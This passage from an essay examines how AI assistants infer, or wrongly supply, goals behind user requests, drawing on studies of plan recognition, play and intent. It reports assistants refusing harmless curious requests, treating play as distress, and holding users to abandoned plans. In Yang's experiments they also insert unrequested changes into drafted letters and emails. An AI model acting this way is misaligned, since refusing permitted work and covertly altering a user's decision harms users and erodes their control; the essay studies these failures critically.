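Memory can narrow exploration too. Hu and colleagues gave models many questions about one of the user's interests and measured how much the answers varied. GPT-4o-mini scored 72 out of 100 for variety without memory and between 54 and 63 with it. This may not bother someone with a settled project, but a user who is browsing will keep seeing similar ideas.

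An assistant that offers help without being asked has more chances to interrupt. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested one that gave advice during a game, and four of the ten players complained about interruptions. One said the assistant "was telling me the answer before I asked it", and another said it commented on every change before they had finished making changes. The players rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the explanations when they had asked for them. This fits Nguyen's account of striving play, in which people want to win but also want to do the work. People also react this way outside games. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reviews earlier research in which people often found unrequested help intrusive.

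A wrong guess does less harm when the assistant asks first. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a participant who was reading remarked, "whatever that means". A researcher playing the assistant asked whether they wanted an explanation, and the participant only had to reply that they didn't need help.

### Play read as distress

A teenager and an assistant are taking turns telling a story about a toaster who became a sea captain. The ship is sinking, and the teenager writes, "There's no hope for me now. Save the teaspoons." The assistant drops the story, says it is concerned, and gives a helpline number.

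Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, argue that researchers and safety systems misclassify young people's play in this way. They studied the official Character.AI server on Discord, where 4,172 users had introduced themselves, half of them giving their age as 13 to 17. Their account of how young people play rests mainly on 148 posts by users under 18. Some described insulting characters to see how they would reply, or staging kidnappings for fun. Others sought out "angst" characters with miserable histories because they wanted to cry, in one case at two in the morning out of boredom. A filter that relies only on wording could easily misclassify this as cruelty or despair. Users also complained that characters turned adventures and family stories into romances, which also supplies a goal the user doesn't have.

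The posts show that young people play in ways that are easy to misread, but not how often that happens. For evidence of such misreading, Blake and colleagues cite other work, including an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which classifiers often labelled Dungeons & Dragons role-play as harmful. They also suggest, as a possible reading of other people's data, that some research on the harms of chatbots has mistaken playful provocation for distress.

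A message can be both playful and distressed. Some young users wrote that dark characters helped them work through difficult feelings, and 15% of those aged 13 to 17 mentioned a mental health concern when they introduced themselves. An assistant that treated every sad story as play would miss real distress, which could be fatal. Lawsuits have linked the suicides of two minors to role-play with AI characters.

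A milder version of this misreading affects people who describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that "seeking validation" was the commonest two-word phrase in models' descriptions of people who ask for personal advice of this kind. They also showed 50 such questions to crowdworkers. When the workers took the question to be addressed to other people, they said in 68% of cases that the asker mainly wanted comfort or reassurance. When they imagined putting it to an AI, they expected mainly comfort or reassurance in 54%. (One group judged what the asker wanted and the other what they themselves would expect, so the wording may account for part of the gap.)

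Wanting reassurance is a very general goal that could lie behind almost any personal question. Wrongly guessing such a general goal usually does little harm, but wrongly guessing that a user wants reassurance can change the answer from "yes, you were rude" to "no, you did nothing wrong". Cheng and colleagues tested whether assuming this goal affects the answer by adjusting the internal activity of Llama models. When they weakened the pattern associated with a user who wants emotional support, the models' answers became less validating.

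### Curiosity read as wrongdoing

After watching a heist film, a user asks how thieves open a safe by listening to it. The assistant replies that it can't help with burglary. The user learns nothing about safes and sees that the assistant took them for a criminal.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) shows how training could lead a model to attribute bad motives to people. The researchers used a language model to write four sets of articles, reports and forum posts about how people use AI assistants. All four sets covered the same tasks, but each gave users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or just getting the task done. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set.

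The copy trained on stories of exploitation attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other copy did so for more than 2%. When a request was ambiguous, the other copies attributed bad intentions 26 to 29 percentage points more often if the user's earlier requests looked exploitative than if they looked helpful. The earlier requests made no difference for the copy trained on exploitation stories.

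The copies also played a game in which they started with $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could send some back. When the other player had returned money generously in ten earlier exchanges, the suspicious copy sent $7.30 on average if the instructions described that player simply as a person, but only $3.70 if they described someone who uses AI assistants. The copy trained on stories of people helping others sent about $8.60 in both cases.

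Suspicion only slightly reduced the help that users received with harmless requests. Kumar and colleagues scored each model on whether it would help directly, help within limits, ask for clarification or refuse. On harmless requests, the suspicious copy scored 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the original model. It was more willing than the original to help with malicious requests, scoring 0.27 against 0.03. A model can attribute bad motives to most of its users and still help them almost as much as before, which counts against treating premise 4 as a consequence of premise 3.

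The training texts were deliberately one-sided, and no real users took part. But the model's beliefs about users shifted even when stories of exploitation made up only 1% of the training text. Real reports on how people use assistants may enter training data too. If those reports describe every idle question as a request for help with a decision, future models may learn to look for a decision behind such questions, although Kumar and colleagues didn't test this.

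### Earlier messages that overrule the present one

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) includes a post in which a user asked an assistant for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the pictures the user had already tried that day, including a surfing scene and some pixel art. It noted that the user had announced several "final" attempts, concluded that they were procrastinating, and refused. The user may have been procrastinating, but someone amusing themselves with pictures on a free afternoon could have sent the same messages.

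Yang collected 118 public reports of assistants that resisted requests, brought up earlier conversations or otherwise mishandled what users wanted. Because Yang searched for such reports, they show that these problems happen but not how often. Two experiments provide stronger evidence.

In the first, each of six models spent ten rounds discussing the removal of a senior employee, Alex, with a simulated executive. The executive then reversed course and asked for a message, such as an email offering Alex the job back. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier discussion, they wrote the message in all 130 runs, so the discussion caused nearly all the failures. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes that the executive hadn't asked for, often an apology.

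The executive never explained the reversal, and a human assistant might also have asked about it. Asking would have been reasonable, but slipping an apology into the email would not have been.

The second experiment tested how people respond to hidden changes. The 360 participants imagined that they had invested in a startup, decided to withdraw, and asked a scripted assistant for a cancellation letter. Sixty of them received a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 of those sent it. Afterwards, 11 of the 45 said that they wanted to cancel and 34 said that they wanted to suspend. Some of the 34 may have changed their minds before sending the letter, since 43% of the people who received the correct letter also ended up preferring to suspend. Participants seldom felt that the assistant had questioned their decision. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 2.57 with the altered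 letter and 2.52 with the correct one.

The users in both experiments had plans, so these results don't support premise 2. They show that an assistant can also go wrong by serving a plan the user has dropped. In his planning theory, Bratman was explaining when it makes sense for people to reconsider their own decisions, which doesn't give an assistant the authority to hold them to those decisions. But an assistant built on the theory may still expect a user to stand by yesterday's decision, because on Bratman's account intentions resist reconsideration.

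But a user can grant that authority. In one of Yang's reports, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant not to write complete code. The programmer later asked for complete code anyway, and was delighted when the assistant declined.

### Plans that the assistant misses

An assistant could avoid all these mistakes by answering only what users literally ask, but it would then make others. The owner of the cracked aquarium would get a figure and perhaps the fact that octopuses have three hearts, but no advice on where to put the octopus. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects a credit card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the customer's checking account, which triggers overdraft fees.

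Sikes and Sreedharan tested how well models can find such hidden goals, using planning puzzles about tasks like stacking blocks and delivering packages. The model received some of a person's goals, the plan the person expected it to follow, and descriptions of the actual situation and the situation as the person believed it to be. It had to list all the person's goals, including the one to five that the researchers had withheld. With the better of two prompts, Gemma-4-26B found 30% to 49% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle, and Qwen3.5-27B found 44% to 75%.

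The models also added goals that the person didn't have. Gemma did this in 17% of its answers and Qwen in 11%. No model asked a question unprompted, which is less surprising because the instructions told them to name the goals. The researchers then had the models ask questions first, with another model answering for the person. Gemma found more of the hidden goals in every type of puzzle, but the share of its answers with false goals rose to 33%. Qwen's share rose to 36%, and it found fewer hidden goals in four of the five types. Some of the increase in false goals may have occurred because the simulated person sometimes gave incorrect answers.

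The researchers chose the goals largely at random, so the models couldn't rely on knowing what people usually want, as the railway clerk does. Because every puzzle had at least one hidden goal, the experiment can't show how often a model would invent a goal for someone who has nothing further in mind, the case premise 3 describes.

Asking users whether they want help doesn't always solve the problem either. *ProAgent* (2025) describes a system that offers help without waiting for a request. In a study with 20 people, participants preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, to being asked whether they needed help. They often found such questions an unnecessary interruption.

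### Which error is worse?

When an assistant misses a plan, the harm can be as small as Marta's lasagne overflowing its dish or as serious as the octopus dying. Supplying a goal usually does less harm, because the user loses a little time or gets a disappointing poem. It can do much more if the assistant acts on the supposed goal, as with the altered letter, or withholds an answer because of it. Premise 4 is therefore true of some supplied goals and false of many others.

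Users can notice an error if they can compare the answer with what they wanted. Someone who asked for a poem about a toaster will notice if the poem is about Brian instead. When an assistant misses the user's plan, the error is often harder to spot, because the user may not know they needed the missing information. A passenger who doesn't realise that the station has several gates won't wonder why the clerk didn't mention a gate.

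Supplied goals are just as hard to spot when the assistant doesn't mention them. The participants in Yang's experiment could read the whole letter, and most of them sent it. Someone browsing can't see the possibilities a narrow answer left out. Spotting the problem is even harder for developers, since the conversation log may show only a thorough answer and a thank-you from the user.

Once a user notices that the assistant has missed a plan, they can often correct it in a sentence, such as "It's for twelve people on Saturday," though the correction comes too late if the octopus has already died. Many goals that the assistant supplies are as easy to correct, with a reply such as "I don't have an octopus." It is harder to correct an assistant that suspects distress or bad intentions, because someone who really was in distress or planning a burglary might deny it in the same words. If the assistant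 has stored a goal it supplied, it may also bring that goal up in a later conversation.

People may not correct an assistant even when doing so is easy. In Yang's second experiment, some participants had an assistant that openly questioned or resisted their decision. They could have gotten the correct letter at once by repeating the instruction, but only 47% to 60% sent the correct letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant complied. Some of those who didn't send it had changed their minds, possibly for good reasons.

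### How often do assistants supply the wrong goal?

None of these studies measures how often assistants wrongly supply goals in ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues recorded what models assumed but had no answers from the people who wrote the messages. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged answers to their own questions, but the researchers had selected the pairs of answers. Participants also said only which answer they preferred, not whether either one had misread their purpose. Yang's experiments and the planning puzzles gave every user a definite goal from the start.

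The survey that could determine the share of idle requests would also help measure this rate, but researchers would have to find out what goal the assistant had assumed. They could prompt the model for its assumption, as Cheng and colleagues did, but its reply may not match what shaped the original answer. Without such a study, a critic can show that supplied goals sometimes do serious harm, but not that they do more harm than missed plans.

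## How can an assistant tell whether a request belongs to a plan?

An assistant would make fewer of these errors if it could tell which requests belong to plans. The railway clerk could do this when asked about a train, and AI researchers have long tried to build programs that can do it too. Their field is called *plan recognition*, which means inferring a person's plan from what they do or say. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe how researchers used it in early dialogue systems to work out what users meant. They also warn that the number of possible plans can grow exponentially when complex actions break down into many smaller ones.

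Most of this work is about working out which plan a person has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) separates that from the question of how far a system can be seen as pursuing any goal at all. An assistant needs to consider both, because any guess about the plan behind the octopus question will be wrong if there isn't one.

Ferguson and Allen (2006), in *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, built an office assistant that could interpret "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class" in three ways. The user might be reporting a wish, and "OK" would be a suitable reply. They might be buying a projector on their own, and the assistant could wish them luck. Or they might be proposing that the assistant help. Ferguson and Allen had the system choose the proposal whenever possible, because it is an assistant. That rule makes sense in a tool for ordering office equipment,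 but a general-purpose assistant that followed it would treat "I'd love to live in Portugal" as a request for help moving there.

### Working backwards from a message to a goal

*Bayesian inverse planning* replaces such rules with probabilities. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do, while inverse planning starts from what someone did and works out the goal. Each candidate goal has a *prior*, which is how probable it was before the person did anything, and a *likelihood*, which is how probable their behaviour would be if they had that goal. Multiplying the two gives the goal a score. Dividing each score by the total for all the candidates gives the *posterior*, the probability of the goal in light of the behaviour:

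P(goal | message) = P(goal) × P(message | goal) / (sum of the same product over all candidate goals)

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, used this method in a system called CLIPS. In one of their two test settings, a person and a robot move around a grid. The person wants one of four coloured gems, and some of the gems are behind locked doors that open with keys of the same colour. CLIPS works in five steps:

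1. It gives the four gems equal priors.
2. For each gem, it works out how the person and the robot could reach it together.
3. It checks how well the person's moves fit each of these plans, allowing for some inefficient moves.
4. It uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to say what they said if they were summarising part of that plan.
5. It combines the results into a posterior for each gem, and the robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

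In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key, but the gem they seem to be heading for requires two keys, so CLIPS has the robot fetch both. Over 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human judges. GPT-4V, a model that could read images, gave it 0.29, little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. Newer models would probably do better. When CLIPS had the person's words but not their moves, its average was only 0.55, and a chat assistant usually has only words.

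CLIPS also rules out remarks that don't belong to a plan, because its model of the person assumes that people speak only to summarise part of one. If someone said "Aren't rubies pretty?", CLIPS would still divide all of its probability among the four gems. Posterior probabilities always add up to 1, so a system that considers only plans will always infer a plan, however badly it fits.

### Adding the no-plan hypothesis

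When an assistant interprets a request, it should consider the *no-plan hypothesis*, that the user intends nothing further, alongside the candidate plans. It can then interpret the question "How long can an octopus survive out of water?" without having to assume that it belongs to a plan.

Suppose the question could come from an octopus owner with an emergency, from someone doing homework or writing fiction, or from someone with no plan. The priors in the table are each group's share of the people who ask an assistant about octopuses out of water. The likelihood is the chance that someone in each group would send only this question, without revealing more. It is low for the owner, who would usually mention the animal. All the numbers are illustrative.

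| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's emergency | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | about 0.001 |
| Homework or fiction | 0.19 | 0.3 | 0.057 | about 0.15 |
| No plan | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.32 | about 0.85 |

An assistant using these numbers would conclude that the user is probably just curious. Without the last row, homework or fiction would get 0.057 out of a total of 0.0575, or 99%. The assistant would then be almost certain that the request was for homework or fiction, only because the only alternative was a rare emergency.

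Suppose the user adds, "Mine has been on the floor two minutes." An owner in an emergency might well write this, so its likelihood is 0.5 under that hypothesis and 0.0001 under each of the others. The posteriors from the first message become the priors for the second. The probability of an emergency rises from about 0.1% to about 87%, with 11% for no plan and 2% for homework or fiction. An assistant that includes the no-plan hypothesis can therefore still recognise a plan when there is good evidence for one.

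The first result depends heavily on the priors. If the prior were 0.40 for no plan and 0.59 for homework or fiction, the posteriors would be 47% and 52%, and the assistant would narrowly favour a plan. Nobody has measured what share of requests belong to no plan, so a designer can't look up the right priors. This uncertainty matters much less after the second message, because the probability of an emergency is still about 88% with the changed priors.

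The priors should also depend on where people use the assistant. On an aquarium shop's website, the prior might be 0.30 for an emergency, 0.10 for homework or fiction, and 0.60 for no plan. The probability of an emergency given the bare question would then be 5%, about 40 times as high as before. The railway clerk benefited from the same effect.

A developer could use a language model to estimate the likelihoods, as CLIPS does, or ask it for the posteriors directly, much as Cheng and colleagues asked models who might have sent a message. But the developer would need to check these estimates against what users say about their own requests. Of the messages the assistant rates 85% likely to belong to no plan, about 85% should come from people who say they had no plan.

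### Programs that leave some actions unexplained

Gal, Reddy and colleagues (2012), in *Plan Recognition in Exploratory Domains*, point out that classical recognisers assumed people form a single plan covering everything they do. They studied TinkerPlots, software that teaches statistics by letting people build models of chance events. One task was to find the probability that it would rain on each of the next four days, given a 75% chance of rain on any day. People experimented, made mistakes and switched between parts of the task instead of following a single plan. Adults took an average of 35 actions per problem, about 15 of which contributed nothing to the solution.

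The researchers wrote recipes for solving each problem. The recogniser searched the record of a person's actions for a set that completed a recipe, and ignored the other actions. The most thorough methods gave the right result for 59 of 62 records. They missed the solutions in the other three because those solutions weren't among the recipes. None of the methods reported a solution that the person hadn't produced.

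This is encouraging for anyone worried about goal imputation, but the recogniser's task was easier than an assistant's. It had recipes only for the problem the student was supposed to be solving. When it found no plan, this meant only that the record contained no complete solution, so a student who tried hard and failed would get the same result as one who was playing with the software.

*CRADLE* (Mirsky, Gal and Shieber, 2017) describes another recogniser for exploratory settings. *Session Analysis using Plan Recognition* (Mirsky, Gal and Tolpin, 2017) reports using it to look for tasks such as buying something or adding an account in 150 customer sessions from a financial company's website. The researchers removed irrelevant and repeated entries, which cut the average session from about 80 entries to fewer than four. Some of the remaining actions still fitted no plan, but CRADLE can leave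 such actions out of its explanation. An older method couldn't explain any complete session until the researchers gave it the same ability.

Leaving an action unexplained is close to accepting that no plan lies behind it. But an assistant can't ignore a stray question the way an analyst can ignore a stray click, because it has to answer. If someone drafting a tenancy agreement suddenly asks about octopuses, treating the question as noise doesn't help the assistant work out what a good answer would be.

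In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) modelled behaviour without a goal as well as goal-seeking behaviour. They moved a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons and had a program compare two explanations of the triangle's path. The triangle could be an "agent" trying to reach one of the balloons, or a "device" following fixed rules about what to do next, such as turning right at a wall. The program gave each explanation a starting probability of one half.

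The odds favored the device explanation by more than 200 million to one when the triangle ran in circles, and the agent explanation by more than 900 to one when it went straight to a balloon. They also favored the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because few simple rules would have got it there at all. For random movement, the device explanation got a probability of 92%, although neither explanation fitted well. A posterior shows which candidate fits best, so an assistant should also check whether any candidate fits well. If none does, the right hypothesis may be missing from the list.

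In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A program that assumed a single fixed goal would have classed the triangle as a device, but once the program allowed for a change of goal, it clearly favoured the agent explanation. An assistant should likewise allow that a user who started with no plan may have since formed one. Ruth, for example, settled on mending clocks after an hour of idle questions. The assistant can treat her question about the depth of a workbench as part of a plan without deciding that she had wanted a workshop from the start.

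*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. A more basic problem for an assistant is that comparing agents with devices would correctly classify a curious user as an agent. Someone who asks how long an octopus lives has the goal of finding out, and asking is a sensible way to reach it. The assistant needs to distinguish between goals that lead to something further and goals that stop at the answer.

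### Actions that are their own goal

People make a similar comparison when they watch someone dance. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) showed adults an animated character who jumped, slid to one side and back, then jumped and slid to the other side. When the scene included coloured balls and boxes, so that the character seemed to be sorting the balls by colour, all 26 viewers said that was his intention. Another 102 people saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 of them said he intended just to make the movements.

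When asked what they had expected Tim to do next, 36 of the 43 people who gave this answer made predictions that fitted a continuation of the pattern. Those who had supplied some other goal in the empty scene split about evenly (15 of 26). In a second experiment, a machine pushed a sleeping Tim along the same path, and none of the 30 viewers said that the movements were the goal. People therefore seem to conclude that the movements are the goal when an action is clearly deliberate but doesn't look like an efficient way of achieving anything else.

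Schachner and Carey explain this with a principle called the Bayesian Occam's razor, which favours the hypothesis that predicted the evidence more specifically. Suppose a computer produces either only even numbers or only powers of two, and it produces 16 and 64. Both hypotheses fit, but powers of two is the better guess. There are 50 even numbers between 1 and 100 but only seven powers of two, so each power of two is about seven times as likely if the computer produces only powers of two, and two in a row are about 51 times as likely. "Tim wanted to move like that" is like the even-number hypothesis because it would fit any movement. It is therefore a worse explanation than "Tim was sorting the balls" when there are balls to sort.

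The same reasoning should keep the no-plan hypothesis from winning every time. People can be idly curious about almost anything, so idle curiosity gives a low probability to any particular message. Few people would ask for a recipe in grams for twelve, with dinner on Saturday, if they weren't cooking for twelve on Saturday. Someone in Marta's position might well write exactly that. (In the octopus example, the priors cover only people who ask about octopuses, so they already allow for the huge range of things people are curious about.)

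Copying human judgement exactly would be a mistake, though. Of the 102 people who saw the empty scene, 33 gave Tim an outside goal, such as trying to reach something overhead, even though nothing was there. Only two said that he had no intention. The question "What was Tim's intention?" may have encouraged such answers by implying that he had one. An assistant instructed to answer "What is the user's goal?" could be influenced in the same way.

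### How people recognise play

Children seem to use inefficiency as a sign of play. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) told 24 children, mostly four- and five-year-olds, three short stories, each about two characters with the same task. The children heard that one character would do what they were supposed to and the other would play. In one story, both had to collect sticks for a fire. One picked them up from the ground, while the other jumped for sticks out of reach in a tree. In another, one character ran straight to a box and the other hopped there in circles. Fourteen children chose the inefficient character as the one playing in all three stories, and nine more did so in two.

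Chu and Schulz call this only suggestive evidence, since the children had to choose one of the two and the inefficient actions were more eye-catching. They also note that a different question might have led the children to call the same character "naughty" or "silly". In later experiments, though, children took on unnecessary effort when asked to play but acted efficiently when asked to help.

These results fit Suits's account of games as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. *Play*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, similarly describes much human play as setting up and tackling arbitrary problems. In a message to an assistant, the obstacle may be a condition with no obvious purpose. Someone who asks for an explanation of mortgages without the letter E is probably playing, because the restriction makes the task harder for no practical reason. But a teacher might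 set the same puzzle for a class, and a condition that looks pointless may matter to the user for reasons they haven't mentioned.

Longer conversations may contain other signs. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left AI agents on a simulated island for hours without a task. They had a language model rate episodes for four signs of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals held lightly. In one episode, an agent made a rule that it had to hop around a ring of eight blocks without touching the ground.

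A developer could look for the same signs in what users write. For example, a user shows several of them by asking for a poem about a toaster as a sea captain, then one about a mutinous kettle, and then dropping both to ask for a ranking of the cutlery by courage. The method would need testing, because Cloos and colleagues studied AI agents, not people using assistants. Even a reliable test for play wouldn't show that the user has no plan, since play can be part of a plan.

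### Clues in the wording and the session

The wording of a message and its place in a conversation offer more ordinary clues. Each one shifts the probabilities, and each has exceptions:

| Clue | Example | More likely | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "Dinner is Saturday" | Plan | Someone idly wondering whether a comet will still be visible on Saturday |
| Practical constraint | "It has to fit on a card" | Plan | A player who limits the poem to one-syllable words |
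| Named recipient | "For my colleague Brian" | Plan | Someone who enjoys imagining Brian's face but won't send it |
| Return to a topic | A third question this week about rents in Lisbon | Plan | Someone who likes daydreaming about Lisbon |
| Drift | Octopuses, then squid ink, then fountain pens | No plan | Someone collecting questions for a pub quiz |

To use a clue, the assistant needs to know how often it appears in requests that belong to a plan compared with requests that don't. Suppose one in five messages about moving to Portugal comes from someone planning a move, so the odds of a plan are 1 to 4. The user mentions that their lease ends in June. If planners mention such a date eight times as often as other people, the odds become 8 to 4, so the user is twice as likely to have a plan as not.

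If the user also asks about schools for a daughter, the assistant could multiply the odds again, but only if this clue is independent of the first. Often it isn't, because a person who is really moving tends to mention leases, schools and removal vans together. Treating each as independent evidence would make the assistant too confident.

A planner may leave out a clue, such as a deadline, because they don't see how it could matter. A missing clue is therefore evidence against a plan only to the extent that a planner would have mentioned it. An owner whose octopus is on the floor would usually say so, but someone choosing a city to retire to in ten years might not mention when they plan to retire.

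Studies of Wikipedia readers offer a way to measure return and drift. In *Hunters, busybodies and the knowledge network building associated with deprivation curiosity*, Lydon-Staley, Zhou and colleagues (2021) treated the pages each of 149 people visited as a network, with stronger links between more similar pages. "Hunters" build tight networks of closely related pages, while "busybodies" build loose ones. In *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership*, Zhou, Patankar and colleagues found both patterns again among 482,760 users of Wikipedia's mobile app in 14 languages. In The New Daily (2024), co-author Dani Bassett describes the hunter as "more goal-oriented" and says busybodies jump around "with seemingly no rhyme or reason".

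The researchers treat the hunter and busybody patterns as styles of curiosity, and either can occur with or without a plan. Bassett says that a hunter may want to solve a problem or to "fill out a model of the world", and the second of these need not lead to anything further. Someone who spends an evening reading about octopus anatomy for its own sake is a hunter with no plan. Someone writing a general-knowledge quiz, who needs one question each on cheese, volcanoes and Olympic rowing, may look like a busybody and still have a plan. An assistant could use these patterns to judge whether a user would like more on the same subject or something new, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the user has a plan.

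### When the messages are identical

Sometimes none of these clues is available. Suppose that 100 people send the bare octopus question, 80 of them out of curiosity and 20 because they are writing a pub quiz, and that both groups are equally likely to use those words. The wording is then no evidence either way, so the probability that a sender has a plan stays at 20%. An assistant that always assumes there is no plan will be wrong about 20 people. If it instead guesses "plan" at random for a fifth of the messages, to match the true proportion, it will be wrong about 32 on average.

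A more capable language model can't reduce the 20 errors from the message alone. It might detect subtle differences in wording that people miss, but there are none here. Earlier conversations could help, but they can also mislead, as the note about the goldfish tank did.

Mistaking the quiz writer for a curious person seldom does harm. It matters far more whether the question comes from the owner of a cracked aquarium. In the illustrative calculation, the chance that it did was about one in 750 after the first message. An owner might reveal the emergency in a second message, but the assistant has to answer the first before seeing it.

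## How should an assistant answer when it cannot see a plan?

An assistant doesn't always need to know whether a request is part of a plan. Some replies about octopuses, for example, are useful both to someone who has an octopus on the floor and to someone with no plan. Other replies are useless if the assistant has misjudged the person's purpose.

### Five ways to reply

An assistant can answer only what the user asked. It can also add a sentence in case the user has a further goal, offer varied options, state an assumption, or ask a question. For the four example messages, these replies might look like this:

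| Reply | Recipe | Octopus | Toaster poem | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The quantities in grams | The survival time | One poem | A short general account |
| Add a sentence | "You may need two dishes." | "If yours is out now, keep its skin wet." | "I can shorten it to fit a card." | "If you have a date in mind, check the visa rules early." |
| Offer options | One large batch or two small ones | Little to vary | A heroic captain, a cowardly one and a drowned one | Daily life, costs and paperwork, a paragraph on each |
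| State an assumption | "I've assumed the original serves four." | "I've assumed you mean a common octopus." | "I've assumed you want it to be funny." | "I've assumed you're only starting to think about it." |
| Ask | "How many does the original serve?" | "Is it out of the water now?" | "Who is it for?" | "What would you like to know?" |

Marta's message makes her plan fairly clear, so the sentence about dishes will probably help her. The assistant needs to ask how many servings the recipe makes only if the recipe doesn't say, because it can't do the arithmetic without that number. This question is about the request itself, because the assistant would need the answer even if she were converting recipes for fun.

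When someone asks for a poem about a toaster without saying why, the assistant should usually just write it. A draft can also draw out some of the information a question would, because someone who needs the poem for a retirement card can see that it is too long and say so. Asking first who the poem is for delays everyone, including people who only wanted a laugh. Writing three poems would offer more choice, but it would give someone with only a minute to spare too much to read.

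"Answer only what was asked" is hardest to apply to the message about Portugal, because "tell me about" leaves almost everything open. Varied options work well here, since someone with a job offer in Lisbon can skip to the paperwork, and someone who has just seen a poster can read about daily life without the assistant treating the move as settled. Stating an assumption is less reliable because it depends on the user noticing and correcting a wrong one.

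### When to act on a guess

Suppose an assistant is considering an addition that would help only users with a particular goal. Let *p* be the probability that this user has the goal, *B* the benefit of the addition if they do, and *C* its cost if they don't. The addition helps on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

A closing sentence on how to keep a stranded octopus alive could save the animal, so let *B* be 100. Reading it takes a curious reader a few seconds, so let *C* be 0.5. With these numbers, saving one octopus is worth making 200 people read a sentence they don't need. The threshold is 0.5/100.5, or about 0.005. In the illustrative calculation, the chance of an emergency was about 0.001 after the bare question, which is too low to include the sentence. After the user added "Mine has been on the floor two minutes," the chance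 was 0.87, far above the threshold.

Now suppose the assistant gives full emergency instructions and leaves out the survival time. An owner might find these slightly more useful, so *B* is 110, but a curious user gets no answer, so *C* is 50. The threshold rises to 50/160, or about 0.31. On the aquarium shop's website, where the bare question meant a 5% chance of an emergency, the assistant should add the sentence but shouldn't replace the answer with emergency instructions. An assistant can act on an unlikely guess if doing so changes its answer only slightly.

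The redirected answer also has to be better than the figure with a sentence added. It is worth only 10 more to an owner and 49.5 less to everyone else, so it is the best choice only when the chance of an emergency is above about 83%. Even for the message about the octopus on the floor, the chance is only just above that.

Whether to include the warning when answering the bare question depends on *B* and *C*, which nobody has measured. About one in 750 people who send that question has an octopus in trouble. Someone willing to have 800 people read an extra sentence to save one octopus should therefore include the warning from the start.

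Sometimes the assistant can word its answer so that it doesn't have to choose. It could write that an octopus can take in some oxygen through its skin while the skin stays wet. This tells a curious user how the animal survives out of water at all, and it tells an owner to keep the skin wet. *C* is then close to zero, so almost any chance of an emergency is enough to justify including the detail.

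Someone asking about Portugal might have a dog, a pension, children or a boat. A sentence about each could pass the test on its own, but together they would make the answer hard to find. The fifth extra sentence burdens the reader more than the first, so the assistant should consider the rest of the reply when it estimates *C*.

The threshold is much higher when an assistant can send emails or make payments, because a wrong guess may be hard to undo. If *B* is 10 and *C* is 1,000, the assistant would have to be more than 99% sure of the goal before acting on it, so it should nearly always ask instead.

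### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to read a user's "immediate desires", meaning what the user wants from this interaction, "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also consider the user's "final goals", the motivations or objectives behind a request. Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them.

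The threshold rule supports this advice about bugs. Mentioning a bug gives the user one more sentence to read, whereas an unrequested fix might break something they left that way on purpose. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The guidance's list of things to attend to doesn't cover a user who wants nothing beyond the request. "Deeper motivations" is broad enough to include wanting a laugh, so Claude could follow the guidance by attributing that minimal goal to whoever asked for the toaster poem. But the guidance's example of a final goal comes from programming, where users nearly always have one.

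OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that more capable models need to go beyond "just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The first of the new version's five values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as helping people "pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). That describes Marta well, but someone can ask for a poem about a toaster without the poem mattering to them.

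In the new version, OpenAI also warns against goal imputation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By the same principle, an assistant that correctly predicted that Ruth would end up mending clocks should still wait for her to choose.

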